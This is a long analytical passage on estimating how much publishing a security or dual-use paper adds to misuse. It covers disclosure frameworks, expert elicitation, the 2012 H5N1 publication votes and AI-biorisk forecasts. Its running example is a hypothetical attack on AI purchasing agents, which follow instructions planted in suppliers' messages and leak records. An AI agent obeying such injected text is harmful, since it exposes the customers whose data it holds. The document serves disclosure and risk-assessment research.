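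The case for reporting the flaw privately first also holds across the range of estimates, provided the report reaches someone who acts on it. If a private report alone would raise m to 0.2, publishing on the same day adds $233,000 of misuse and prevents none. Waiting D months after the report multiplies that figure by e^(−(r + m)D), regardless of B and p, so a three-month wait reduces it to about $95,000. Over the full range of r and m, a three-month wait removes between 11% and 91% of the uplift.

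That calculation assumes attackers learn nothing from the repair. Rescorla thought private fixes were generally impossible for open-source software, where anyone can read the changes. A vendor that runs its purchasing agent on its own servers can fix the agent without showing anyone the code.

Whether to publish after the wait depends on the paper's other benefits. An author who values them at $30 million can publish wherever the true figure falls in the range. If she values them at $1 million, the range is too wide to decide, and she first needs better evidence about B.

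### Where the model fails

A constant m fits real repairs poorly, as Verizon's figures suggested. In Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, organisations closed half of their flaws in the first month but left 16% open for more than a year. At a constant rate, fewer than one in 4,000 would have stayed open that long. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* gives a median repair time of 100 days, with 25% of flaws still open after a year, whereas a constant rate would leave about 8%.

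Differences between kinds of equipment explain part of this. Cyentia found that half of the flaws in Microsoft systems were closed within 36 days, compared with 369 days for network devices. Suppose flaws are closed at the network-device pace on about a third of targets, and fast enough on the rest to match the overall figures. With B, p and r as in the main example, the gross uplift is about $177,000, and the slow third accounts for 80% of it. A single rate based on the one-month half-life would give $88,000.

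The inputs also change together. Disclosure tends to bring attacks forward, so it may raise B as well as m, at least for a while. If publication raised m to 0.2 but doubled the attacks, the net uplift would be −$533,000 instead of −$1.03 million. If it tripled them, almost all of the benefit would disappear. Vendors react too, and *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a deadline affects the speed and quality of their patches.

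Prior availability and rediscovery are probably linked as well. A technique that many attackers already have is usually easy to find, so p and r tend to be high or low together. Higher values of either lower the uplift, so very large and very small estimates are more likely than in the simulation with independent inputs.

A single figure for loss per success hides rare catastrophes. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the average loss was about 160 times the median, and 0.17% of events cost more than $1 billion. If one successful purchasing-agent attack in 100,000 caused a $500 million loss, that would add $5,000 to the average and double B, even though the chance of such a loss among the 93 extra successes would be only about 0.1%. An author should report that chance separately, because many small thefts and a remote chance of disaster can produce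 the same average.

The average loss may be infinite in theory. A tail index describes how quickly large losses become rarer, and if it is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite average in complaints to the French Gendarmerie. The findings may differ because police complaints cover different incidents than collections of large losses do. Real losses have some upper limit, but at an index of 0.65, raising the assumed limit tenfold more than doubles the average, so B would depend on a limit that nobody has measured.

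Attackers can also learn from one another, but the formula treats each of them as rediscovering the technique alone. In one of Cosandal and colleagues' models, every active attacker attracts others. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attacker population grows more slowly than defenders can discover flaws and more slowly than they can patch them. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attackers that the average is infinite.

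In the main example, if attacks grew by 4% a month after publication, the total loss with the paper would be $10 million instead of $2 million. At 5%, the same as the mitigation rate, the total would be infinite. In practice it would be finite because the supply of attackers runs out, and Cosandal and colleagues have a second model in which interest fades. Sharing can also lower the uplift, because it would spread the technique even without the paper.

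Later papers can extend an attack or get around its fix. If each paper, including the later ones, leads on average to 0.3 others that would not have existed, and each of those adds as much misuse, the estimate rises from $467,000 to $667,000. Some later papers will describe defences, which belong in the mitigation rate. An author can't foresee all of this work, but she can include the follow-ups that look likely. In the three-group example, the 10% chance mentioned earlier of someone building a finished tool adds about $870,000, more than the text itself.

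## Published frameworks for judging a paper

The worked example produced too wide a range for an author to pick one figure and expect others to accept it. Several published frameworks might help her justify a figure, or at least a decision. Most are lists of questions about attackers, defenders and forms of release.

### Four tests of a defensible estimate

An estimate of uplift is defensible if it passes four tests.

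1. It names its baseline. In the office-lock example, the same full paper had a net uplift of −4 break-ins compared with silence and 12 compared with redaction.
2. Independent raters who have the same facts reach similar answers. If they don't, the figure mostly reflects who did the rating.
3. People can check its claims against what happens later.
4. It shows its uncertainty, with a range wide enough to cover the values that informed people would defend.

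The $467,000 estimate for the purchasing-agent paper is measured against a stated baseline, the absence of the paper, and includes a range. It can't pass the other two tests because its inputs are invented, so another rater would have no reason to choose the same ones and there is no real flaw to track.

Nobody can observe how much a paper adds to misuse, since that would mean seeing the world without the paper. But an estimate depends on smaller claims that people can check, such as a prediction that vendors will fix the flaw within five months or that nobody will post working code in the first 90 days. Researchers have checked broader claims about disclosure in much the same way. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, for example, compares attack records.

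An author can sometimes defend her procedure even when she can't defend the resulting estimate. Suppose she writes down her baseline, gives two colleagues the same facts, asks the vendors for their repair dates and records why she chose each input. Her estimate may still be wrong by a factor of 100, because nobody knows how many criminals would try the attack. But a critic can see which input caused the error and replace it. Some decisions also don't require an exact number. In the worked example, reporting the flaw privately before publishing reduced misuse whatever the inputs, as long as the vendors acted on the report.

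### When disclosure helps security

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire wrote about disclosure in response to two slogans, the software experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships." According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he reconciled them by rating a disclosure on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

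| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Swire's model clearly favours disclosure in the open-source case and secrecy in the military case. The purchasing-agent paper probably belongs under information sharing, because criminals and vendors would both learn a lot from it. The right decision then depends on whether it would help criminals or vendors more. The model can't settle that because it uses high and low rankings without numbers, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out.

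Swire also considered how much attackers learn from each attempt. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well if attackers can probe a defence easily and often. For example, if each probe has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden flaw, an attacker has a 95% chance of finding it with 300 probes, but only about a 5% chance if the vendor blocks the account after five.

Experts can disagree even about this factor. On a security mailing list in September 2004, Dave Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that an attacker may not have continuous access to software running on someone else's system. Both points apply to purchasing agents, since some customers run their own copies and others use an agent on the vendor's servers.

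Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They analysed the question with game theory. When the government already knows of a weak point, releasing information about it makes terrorists more likely to learn of it. It usually also makes an attack less likely to succeed, because owners and outside analysts improve the defences. If k is the chance that attackers know of the weakness and s is the chance that an attack on it succeeds, then in the simplest case release reduces the expected loss when

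k₁ × s₁ < k₀ × s₀

where 0 means without release and 1 means with it. Suppose release raises k from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3. The product falls from 0.30 to 0.27, so release helps slightly. If k had started at 0.2, the product would have risen from 0.10 to 0.27. The earlier comparison of attackers and repair times followed the same reasoning.

Shapiro and Siegel advise governments always to release information about a weakness when terrorists probably know of it already and the protective gain is large, and never to release it when that probability and the gain are both small. To judge quickly what terrorists know, they suggest asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness and whether a directed internet search would reveal it. Unless the search is blind, it will tend to overstate how available the information already was (p).

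They also considered attackers who choose among several targets, since better defences at one can send attackers to another. Suppose criminals spread their attempts evenly over the three purchasing-agent vendors, and two vendors fix the flaw. Successful attacks fall by two-thirds if the criminals don't adjust, but may not fall at all if they all switch to the third vendor. In that case, an author who counts only the share of customers protected would overstate the benefit of publishing.

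The best way to share information depends on its type. For target-specific information, which concerns a weakness the government knows about, officials can usually tell the owner privately, but the owner may not act. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator left certain weapons out of its security rules for power plants because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public exposure can pressure companies in such cases.

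General information helps people discover weaknesses that nobody in government has noticed. Sharing it privately works less well because officials may not know whom to ask. Shapiro and Siegel describe two researchers who used public data on fingerprint readers to study a US border check. They found that a terrorist could get through by degrading his fingerprints, and that checking more fingers would make this harder. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, so they had not sent the data to anyone who might have found it.

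### Frameworks for AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe applied this kind of analysis to scientific papers. They ask what publication does for attackers and what it does for defenders.

| Factor | Questions about attackers | Questions about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would they discover the knowledge themselves, or get it from one another? | Would they have found it, or known of the danger, anyway? |
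| Absorption and application | Will they read and understand the paper? Does it contain all they need? | Can they understand it and use it to build a defence? |
| Resources for finding solutions | – | How many more people will work on a fix? |
| Availability of solutions | – | Would a superficial change remove the weakness? Can defenders detect the attack? |
| Spreading the solution | – | Can one party apply it centrally, or must many people adopt it? |

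Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether knowledge meant for one side can help the other. Attackers can study a detector's design to learn how to evade it. Knowledge useful to attackers doesn't always help defenders, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A paper about the purchasing-agent attack should be very useful to defenders, because vendors can test their products with the messages that trigger the leak.

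An author who works through these questions reaches a judgement about whether publication would increase or reduce misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend repeating the assessment for each form of release, such as a paper without code. They give no weights for the factors and leave how to measure them to later work. Because they also leave out accidents and all benefits of publishing unrelated to security, they say the result should be only one input to a decision about publication norms.

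Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path from research to harm into three stages. The first is awareness, when attackers learn of a capability and come to believe it would help them. The second is deployment, which depends on whether they can reproduce the capability, find skilled people and fit it into what they already do. The third is sustained use, when attackers continue because the returns are good. A gang that already runs invoice fraud could fit the purchasing-agent attack into its business, but might drop it if stolen records sold for too little.

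These stages help in judging the claim that nobody has misused a technique yet. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use much less likely. But misuse could quickly become easier if someone built one, and Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that wider access is hard to reverse.

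Ovadya and Whittlestone also list what a field would need to manage risky releases, including guidelines for choosing among release options and organisations to apply them. They work out only the release options in detail. An author can use the paper to find alternatives to full publication, but it has no rule for choosing one.

Proposed models for such a system include laboratory biosafety and ethics review. In biosafety, outside bodies such as the CDC assign microorganisms to safety levels, each with its own procedures. Ethics boards bring in outside experts to review research on human subjects, and can suspend a study they have approved. By contrast, researchers who rate their own attack papers have no outside body to set the level.

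In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations intended to preserve the benefits of publishing new research while reducing the harm. The organisation had consulted people from across AI research, according to its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. Such advice can improve the research community's habits, but an author would still need a way to estimate how much her own paper adds to misuse.

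Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and their colleagues designed a framework for AI models whose weights anyone can download. The summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Specify the threat model, which describes who would attack what, and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
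3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how difficult it is to defend against that marginal risk.
6. State the uncertainty and assumptions in the analysis.

The steps also work fairly well for attack papers, which, like open models, are hard to withdraw once released. An author can replace "open models" with "this paper" in each step. Step 2 then covers what criminals can already do, and in step 4 the author estimates the gross uplift.

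Kapoor and Bommasani found that existing research was not enough to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. For example, a study showing that a model can explain an attack may seem to conflict with one showing that attackers can already find the explanation online, even when both are right.

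### Three frameworks and the purchasing-agent paper

The next table applies three of these frameworks to the purchasing-agent paper, with the marginal-risk steps adapted as above.

| Issue | Shapiro and Siegel | Shevlane and Dafoe | Kapoor and Bommasani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No public release | Restraint across the whole field | What criminals can do without the paper |
| What criminals already know | Look for visible signs and search online | Ask whether they would discover or share it | Analyse the existing risk |
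| Repairs that publication causes | Included | Included | No separate step |
| Benefits unrelated to security | Included | Left out | No separate step |
| Uncertainty | No set method | No set method | State it, with the assumptions |

All three frameworks require the author to find out what criminals already know and how hard the attack is to defend against, even if she only wants to know the direction of the effect. The adapted marginal-risk steps mainly produce a gross figure, because none of them involves checking whether publication would speed up the repair. The other two frameworks produce a judgement about the net effect.

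None of the three frameworks defines how much added misuse is too much. They also offer little help with timing, although the worked estimate depended heavily on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would discover the technique independently, but an author needs to know whether that would take a month or ten years. Shapiro and Siegel model a race to find weaknesses, but their practical advice is to compare how good each side is at searching. None of the frameworks includes a method for deciding how many days to wait between telling the vendors and publishing.

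Two careful raters could reach opposite recommendations using Shapiro and Siegel's framework. One might call the paper target-specific because it describes a flaw in three named products, and recommend telling the vendors privately. The other might call it general because other companies' agents could have the same weakness. This rater would lean towards publication, out of concern that a private report would miss those companies and researchers who could find a better defence.

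Two raters using Shevlane and Dafoe's factors might disagree about whether a superficial change would remove the weakness. One might count limiting each agent's access to records as a fix, while the other might object that the agents would still follow instructions in suppliers' messages. If the first rater sets the mitigation rate (m) at 0.2 a month and the second sets it at 0.02, the worked example gives gross uplifts of $233,000 and $583,000. If they also set p at 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, the figures become $133,000 and $750,000. Despite these different estimates, both could write that some criminals have the technique and that a partial defence exists.

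Raters using different frameworks could also choose different baselines. If a rival team will publish the same attack next month, a rater who follows Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide rule ignores the rival's paper, while a rater using the marginal-risk steps could count it as part of what criminals will soon have anyway. The second rater's estimate would then be much lower, even if the two agreed on every fact.

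### Adding up scores

A committee with many papers to review may want one number for each. A common shortcut is to score each factor from 0 to 3 and add the scores. But these scores are ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are, so a 2 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad.

The table scores three invented papers on the report's four main factors. The last column uses the gross uplift formula and assumes 200 attempts a month and a loss of $5,000 per success. Rates are per month.

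| Paper | New to attackers | Slow to rediscover | Easy to use | Slow to fix | Total score | Gross uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (p = 0.1) | 3 (r = 0.01) | 0 (S = 0.0001) | 3 (m = 0.02) | 9 | $3,000 |
| B | 2 (p = 0.5) | 2 (r = 0.1) | 2 (S = 0.1) | 2 (m = 0.1) | 8 | $250,000 |
| C | 1 (p = 0.9) | 1 (r = 0.5) | 3 (S = 0.6) | 1 (m = 0.5) | 6 | $60,000 |

Paper A has the highest score and by far the lowest uplift. Almost nobody can make the attack work, so its novelty and slow fix matter little. When the scores are added, high scores on three factors can make up for a zero on the fourth. In the formula, a success probability near zero brings the whole uplift close to zero. A committee that withheld every paper scoring 9 or more would block paper A and publish paper B, which adds about 83 times as much misuse.

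The numbers for the levels are also arbitrary. If the committee numbered the top level 10 instead of 3, the levels would stay in the same order, but the totals would become 30 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C. Paper C would now rank above paper B.

Adding scores can work if each point stands for the same multiple, such as a tenfold increase, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. The committee would then need to estimate those quantities, which scoring was supposed to avoid. The rediscovery and mitigation rates would still need to be handled separately, because the formula adds them together.

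Swire avoids this fault by ranking the effects on attackers and defenders separately, each as high or low. But his model doesn't settle cases where both are high.

### Whether raters agree

Shapiro and Siegel, Shevlane and Dafoe, and Ovadya and Whittlestone did not test whether independent raters reach similar answers with their frameworks. We found no later study that tested this for these frameworks or the others described here.

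The closest evidence is Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 US homeland security officials, all from the alumni network of one postgraduate centre. It found no consensus on the trade-off between secrecy and openness. One local official wanted secrecy because terrorists watch government websites. An industry official thought that terrorists would find the information anyway, but that under-resourced agencies might not.

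When asked about an unspecified weakness, 45.5% of the officials said the possibility of reducing it through independent analysis would count for a lot in their decision, and another 45.5% said it would count for a little. The officials didn't rate the same real case using the same framework, so the survey doesn't measure agreement between raters. But it suggests that experience in a field doesn't give people a common way of weighing disclosure.

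A proper test would give several raters the same set of papers and the same background facts. It would also have to allow for agreement by chance. If two raters each call 80% of papers low-risk at random, they will agree about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 76% of papers, kappa would be only 0.25, or a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Organisers could also have the raters assess papers from several years ago and compare their predictions about repair times and working code with what happened. They would have to leave out famous cases because raters might remember them.

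Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Security researchers may all underestimate how hard novices find an attack, and two colleagues who want a paper published may make the same generous assumptions. Using raters from different backgrounds would be a harder test, as the master-key dispute between a computer scientist and locksmiths suggests.

### Checklists that expose reasons

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that a checklist is meant to bring out people's reasons, so it shouldn't have to meet the standards of a measuring instrument. Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote theirs to make a polarised debate more precise, and say they are not arguing for any specific approach to release. Kapoor and Bommasani present their framework partly as a way to clarify disagreements.

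This is a good defence when people use the answers to find where they disagree. Suppose two reviewers argue over whether to publish the purchasing-agent paper. Their answers show that both think few criminals have the attack, but only one believes the vendors can fix it quickly. The author can then ask the vendors for a test version of the fix and check whether the attack still works. Without the checklist, they might have kept arguing about openness in general.

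The defence fails once someone uses the answers to make automatic decisions. If a conference rejects every paper above a certain score, it is using the score as a measurement. Authors can then reasonably ask whether other reviewers would have given the same score, and whether papers above the limit have led to more misuse than papers below it.

An author can also use a checklist to justify a decision she has already made. She could reduce this risk by answering the questions before she decides and writing down which answers would change her mind. For the purchasing-agent paper, she might commit to withholding the details if any of the three vendors still has no fix after 90 days. Reviewers could later check whether she kept that commitment.

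Who answers the questions also matters. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey, 53% of officials thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked, and 40% gave the possibility of backlash a lot of weight. The risk of backlash gives officials a reason to favour secrecy even when openness would protect more people. Publishing helps researchers' careers, so an author's own answers are likely to favour publication. Someone who gains nothing from the paper should answer the same questions separately, before seeing the author's answers.

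## Asking experts for the numbers

A second reviewer can show where an author has been too generous to herself, but most of the inputs to the worked example would still be guesses. The usual way to improve on guesses about quantities nobody can measure directly is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists. Nuclear regulators have used it on a large scale. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a risk assessment of five US nuclear power plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

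### From a question to a number

The organiser first writes a question that all the experts will understand the same way. For the purchasing-agent paper, it could be, "If the author tells all three vendors on March 1 and publishes the full text on June 1, on what share of customers' agents will the attack still work on September 1?" "How quickly will vendors fix the flaw?" is too vague, because one expert may picture the first vendor's patch and another the last customer's update. Each expert answers the precise question twice, once as written and once assuming the author never publishes. The gap between the two answers shows how much the expert thinks publication would speed up the repair.

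*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a carefully worded question about how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Solving a task means succeeding at it more than nine times out of ten. Even precise questions can mislead. When Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from a ransomware study to AI models, the answers differed systematically from those of the human experts. They traced the difference to an ambiguity in what one question assumed, and the two sets of answers agreed after they reworded that question.

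Next, the experts answer alone and write down their reasons, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In one common version, the IDEA protocol, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. A facilitator then shares the answers and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them. An engineer might explain that customers can postpone updates, which an academic hadn't known. Each expert then revises their answers privately, and the organiser combines the final answers.

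It matters who is on the panel. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises many assessments of risky research for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect what terrorists can do. A panel for the purchasing-agent paper would need people who know how the agents work and someone who knows how criminals sell stolen records.

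### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In it, experts answer questions, read an anonymous summary of the group's views and answer again, traditionally until their answers converge. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

When experts' estimates converge, they may have learned from one another, or the minority may simply have given up. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which uses a rival method, criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. Newer versions such as IDEA have less of this problem because they end after a second round and keep any remaining disagreement.

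The rival method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

The calibration score C compares these expected shares (pₖ) with the shares of true answers that actually fell in each part of the expert's ranges (sₖ). For N questions,

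C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse by bad luck. A second score, I, measures how informative the expert's answers are, and rises as the ranges get narrower. The weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. As *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains, the organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score when it is treated as one more expert.

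The table shows an invented panel with ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05. The last column gives each expert's answer to a real question about the purchasing-agent flaw.

| Expert | True answers in the four parts of the range | C | I | Weight | Chance that repair takes over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor engineer | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 75% | 20% |
| Police investigator | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
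| Academic | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% | 90% |

A simple average of the three answers is 50%, while the weighted answer is 25%. The academic gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. A well-calibrated expert would expect about one to fall outside.

The weights can be very uneven. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. The weighting lowered the panel's estimate of patients' risk of death in every case. If those two did well partly by luck, their test results were a poor reason to give the other seven participants so little weight.

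More test questions reduce the role of luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the model probably needs more than ten. The questions should also be independent. If ten questions are about patches released in the same week, a single surprise could make an expert wrong on all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables* proposes a correction for this.

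Researchers disagree about whether Cooke's weights improve estimates. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to early comparisons with simple averaging. These comparisons judged both methods by a combined score, calibration multiplied by information, which Cooke's weights reward, and used the same questions that had set the weights. A later analysis of 62 studies set the weights on some questions and tested them on others. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, by researchers who use Cooke's model, presents the results as strong support for it. The analysis answers the second objection but not the first, because it still compared the methods by their combined scores.

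### Test questions for misuse

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer nobody knows yet but everyone will know later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* allows for answers that arrive while the study is under way. Several questions about attacks on AI systems could work in this way:

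- How many days will these three vendors take to fix five other flaws that researchers have already reported to them?
- Of the next 50 published flaws in software for building AI agents, how many will have public exploit code within 90 days?
- If 20 programmers get an older attack paper and two days to work, how many will make the attack succeed?
- How many attempts will ten decoy agents record next month?

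Questions like these would make it easier to check an estimate's claims against later events. They would also show which experts give ranges that are too narrow, a common fault that even long discussion may not correct.

The test questions all concern things that somebody can observe. They can't cover how many criminals secretly know a technique, because the organiser would never learn the answer. An engineer who predicts repair times well may know nothing about criminals, so weights earned on repair questions should apply only to estimates of repair. The organiser's choice of questions can also unintentionally decide who gets more weight. In the invented panel, ten questions about patches would favour the engineer, and ten about fraud would probably favour the investigator.

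### Two votes on bird flu

Experts have judged individual papers before. In 2011 the NSABB, the US biosecurity board, reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza spreads in people. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, the board advised in December that key details of both studies be withheld. It wanted to inform the public that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat without revealing how to make it one.

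The two teams revised their manuscripts after a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

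The majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. They thought the data might help health officials monitor flu viruses and choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

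The six dissenters called the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his airborne viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, which was known to be highly pathogenic in people. They also doubted the benefits would come soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

One reading of the reversal is that the board changed its advice when the evidence changed, as experts should. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board considered, among other things, new and clarified information in the manuscripts, security information, and unpublished data on the disease. By one account in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets.

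The other reading is that the board's judgement was unreliable. Both reviews covered the same experiments, so if a clearer description was enough to reverse the advice, the first review had relied on a misunderstanding. Even after reading the same manuscript and hearing the same briefings, a third of the members disagreed with the rest about whether it would enable misuse.

The board may also have changed its mind about the benefits rather than the risk. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed a better understanding of the public-health implications had influenced the decision. If so, the members' estimates of uplift could have stayed the same.

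The published report can't settle this because it contains no probabilities. Suppose every member would vote to publish if they thought the chance of serious misuse was below 1%, and against if they thought it was higher. Twelve estimates of 0.9% and six of 1.1% would produce the same vote as twelve of 0.01% and six of 30%. The board also set no date for "near-term", so later events could not clearly show which side was right. If each member had written down a probability with and without publication, in the autumn and again in March, the board could have seen which estimate had changed and why.

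### How reliable experts have been

Biosecurity specialists disagree widely when they do give numbers. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used a Delphi survey to ask 59 people how likely it was that a biological weapons attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The participants worked in biology, medicine, public health, security and international affairs. They answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

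The final answers ran from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%, and people with a background in biology gave lower estimates. The average corresponds to about 8% a year, but the answers varied so widely that calling it the experts' view would be misleading. Later events would do little to settle the disagreement. Ten years without an attack would rule out only the answers of 100%, since the average answer still implies a 42.5% chance of no attack.

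An earlier survey by the US senator Richard Lugar had similar problems. People cited it as evidence that the risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was as high as 50% over five years. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examined the answers and found that unusually many were between 50% and 59%. Some of those respondents may have chosen 50% because they had no idea how likely an attack was.

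#### Probabilities for people who choose

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment covering 28 pathogens. Dozens of specialists supplied probabilities for each stage of an attack, such as which target and pathogen terrorists would choose and whether they could obtain the pathogen. The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found statistical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) summarised the criticism in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, writing that the detail created an illusion of precision.

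The committee's main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. Terrorists pick the best target and weapon available to them, so the probability of each choice depends on what defenders do. The committee recommended modeling which attack would best serve the attacker's goals instead of asking experts how likely each choice is.

Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes a threat look insignificant, as it would have done for the attacks of September 11. This argument is less convincing, because although the chance that terrorists would choose those particular buildings was small, a complete model adds up the chances for every target they might have chosen, and that total need not be small.

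The first objection applies to attack papers. An expert might estimate that 200 criminals would try the purchasing-agent attack each month, but that number will fall if another fraud pays better and rise if the first few thieves get rich. Experts could instead estimate what an attempt costs and what it earns, and a model could use those estimates to calculate how many criminals would find it worthwhile.

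#### Forecasts about AI and biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Its report, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It was 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders.

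Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The risk estimates are much harder to check than that forecast. Even fifty years without such an epidemic might not settle whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%, since the probability of seeing none would be 86% in the first case and 47% in the second.

In a later FRI survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions that could be checked within months. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what the laboratory trial with 153 novices would find, before its results came out. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do.

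| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have done worst because people forget how hard their own skills were to learn. This was one trial, and its groups were too small to establish the ranking firmly. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the inventor of an attack for the estimate of S.

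Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Correcting only the first mistake would have raised the risk estimate, perhaps too far. The median estimate in the later survey was still 0.3%, although AI had already met the condition that raised the earlier panel's estimate to 1.5%. This suggests that conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met, though the results don't strictly contradict each other because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak.

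The estimates of epidemic risk also varied widely, with the middle half of the 77 forecasters giving risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues then tried something close to Cooke's idea by picking out the 15 people who had done best on 12 laboratory questions with known answers. That group's median was 0.18%, and the middle half of its estimates still covered a 70-fold range.

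The whole group's estimates moved much closer together after the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's answers. Of the 65 who took part again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The convergence could reflect learning or a wish to stay near the group, and only learning would make the new estimates more accurate.

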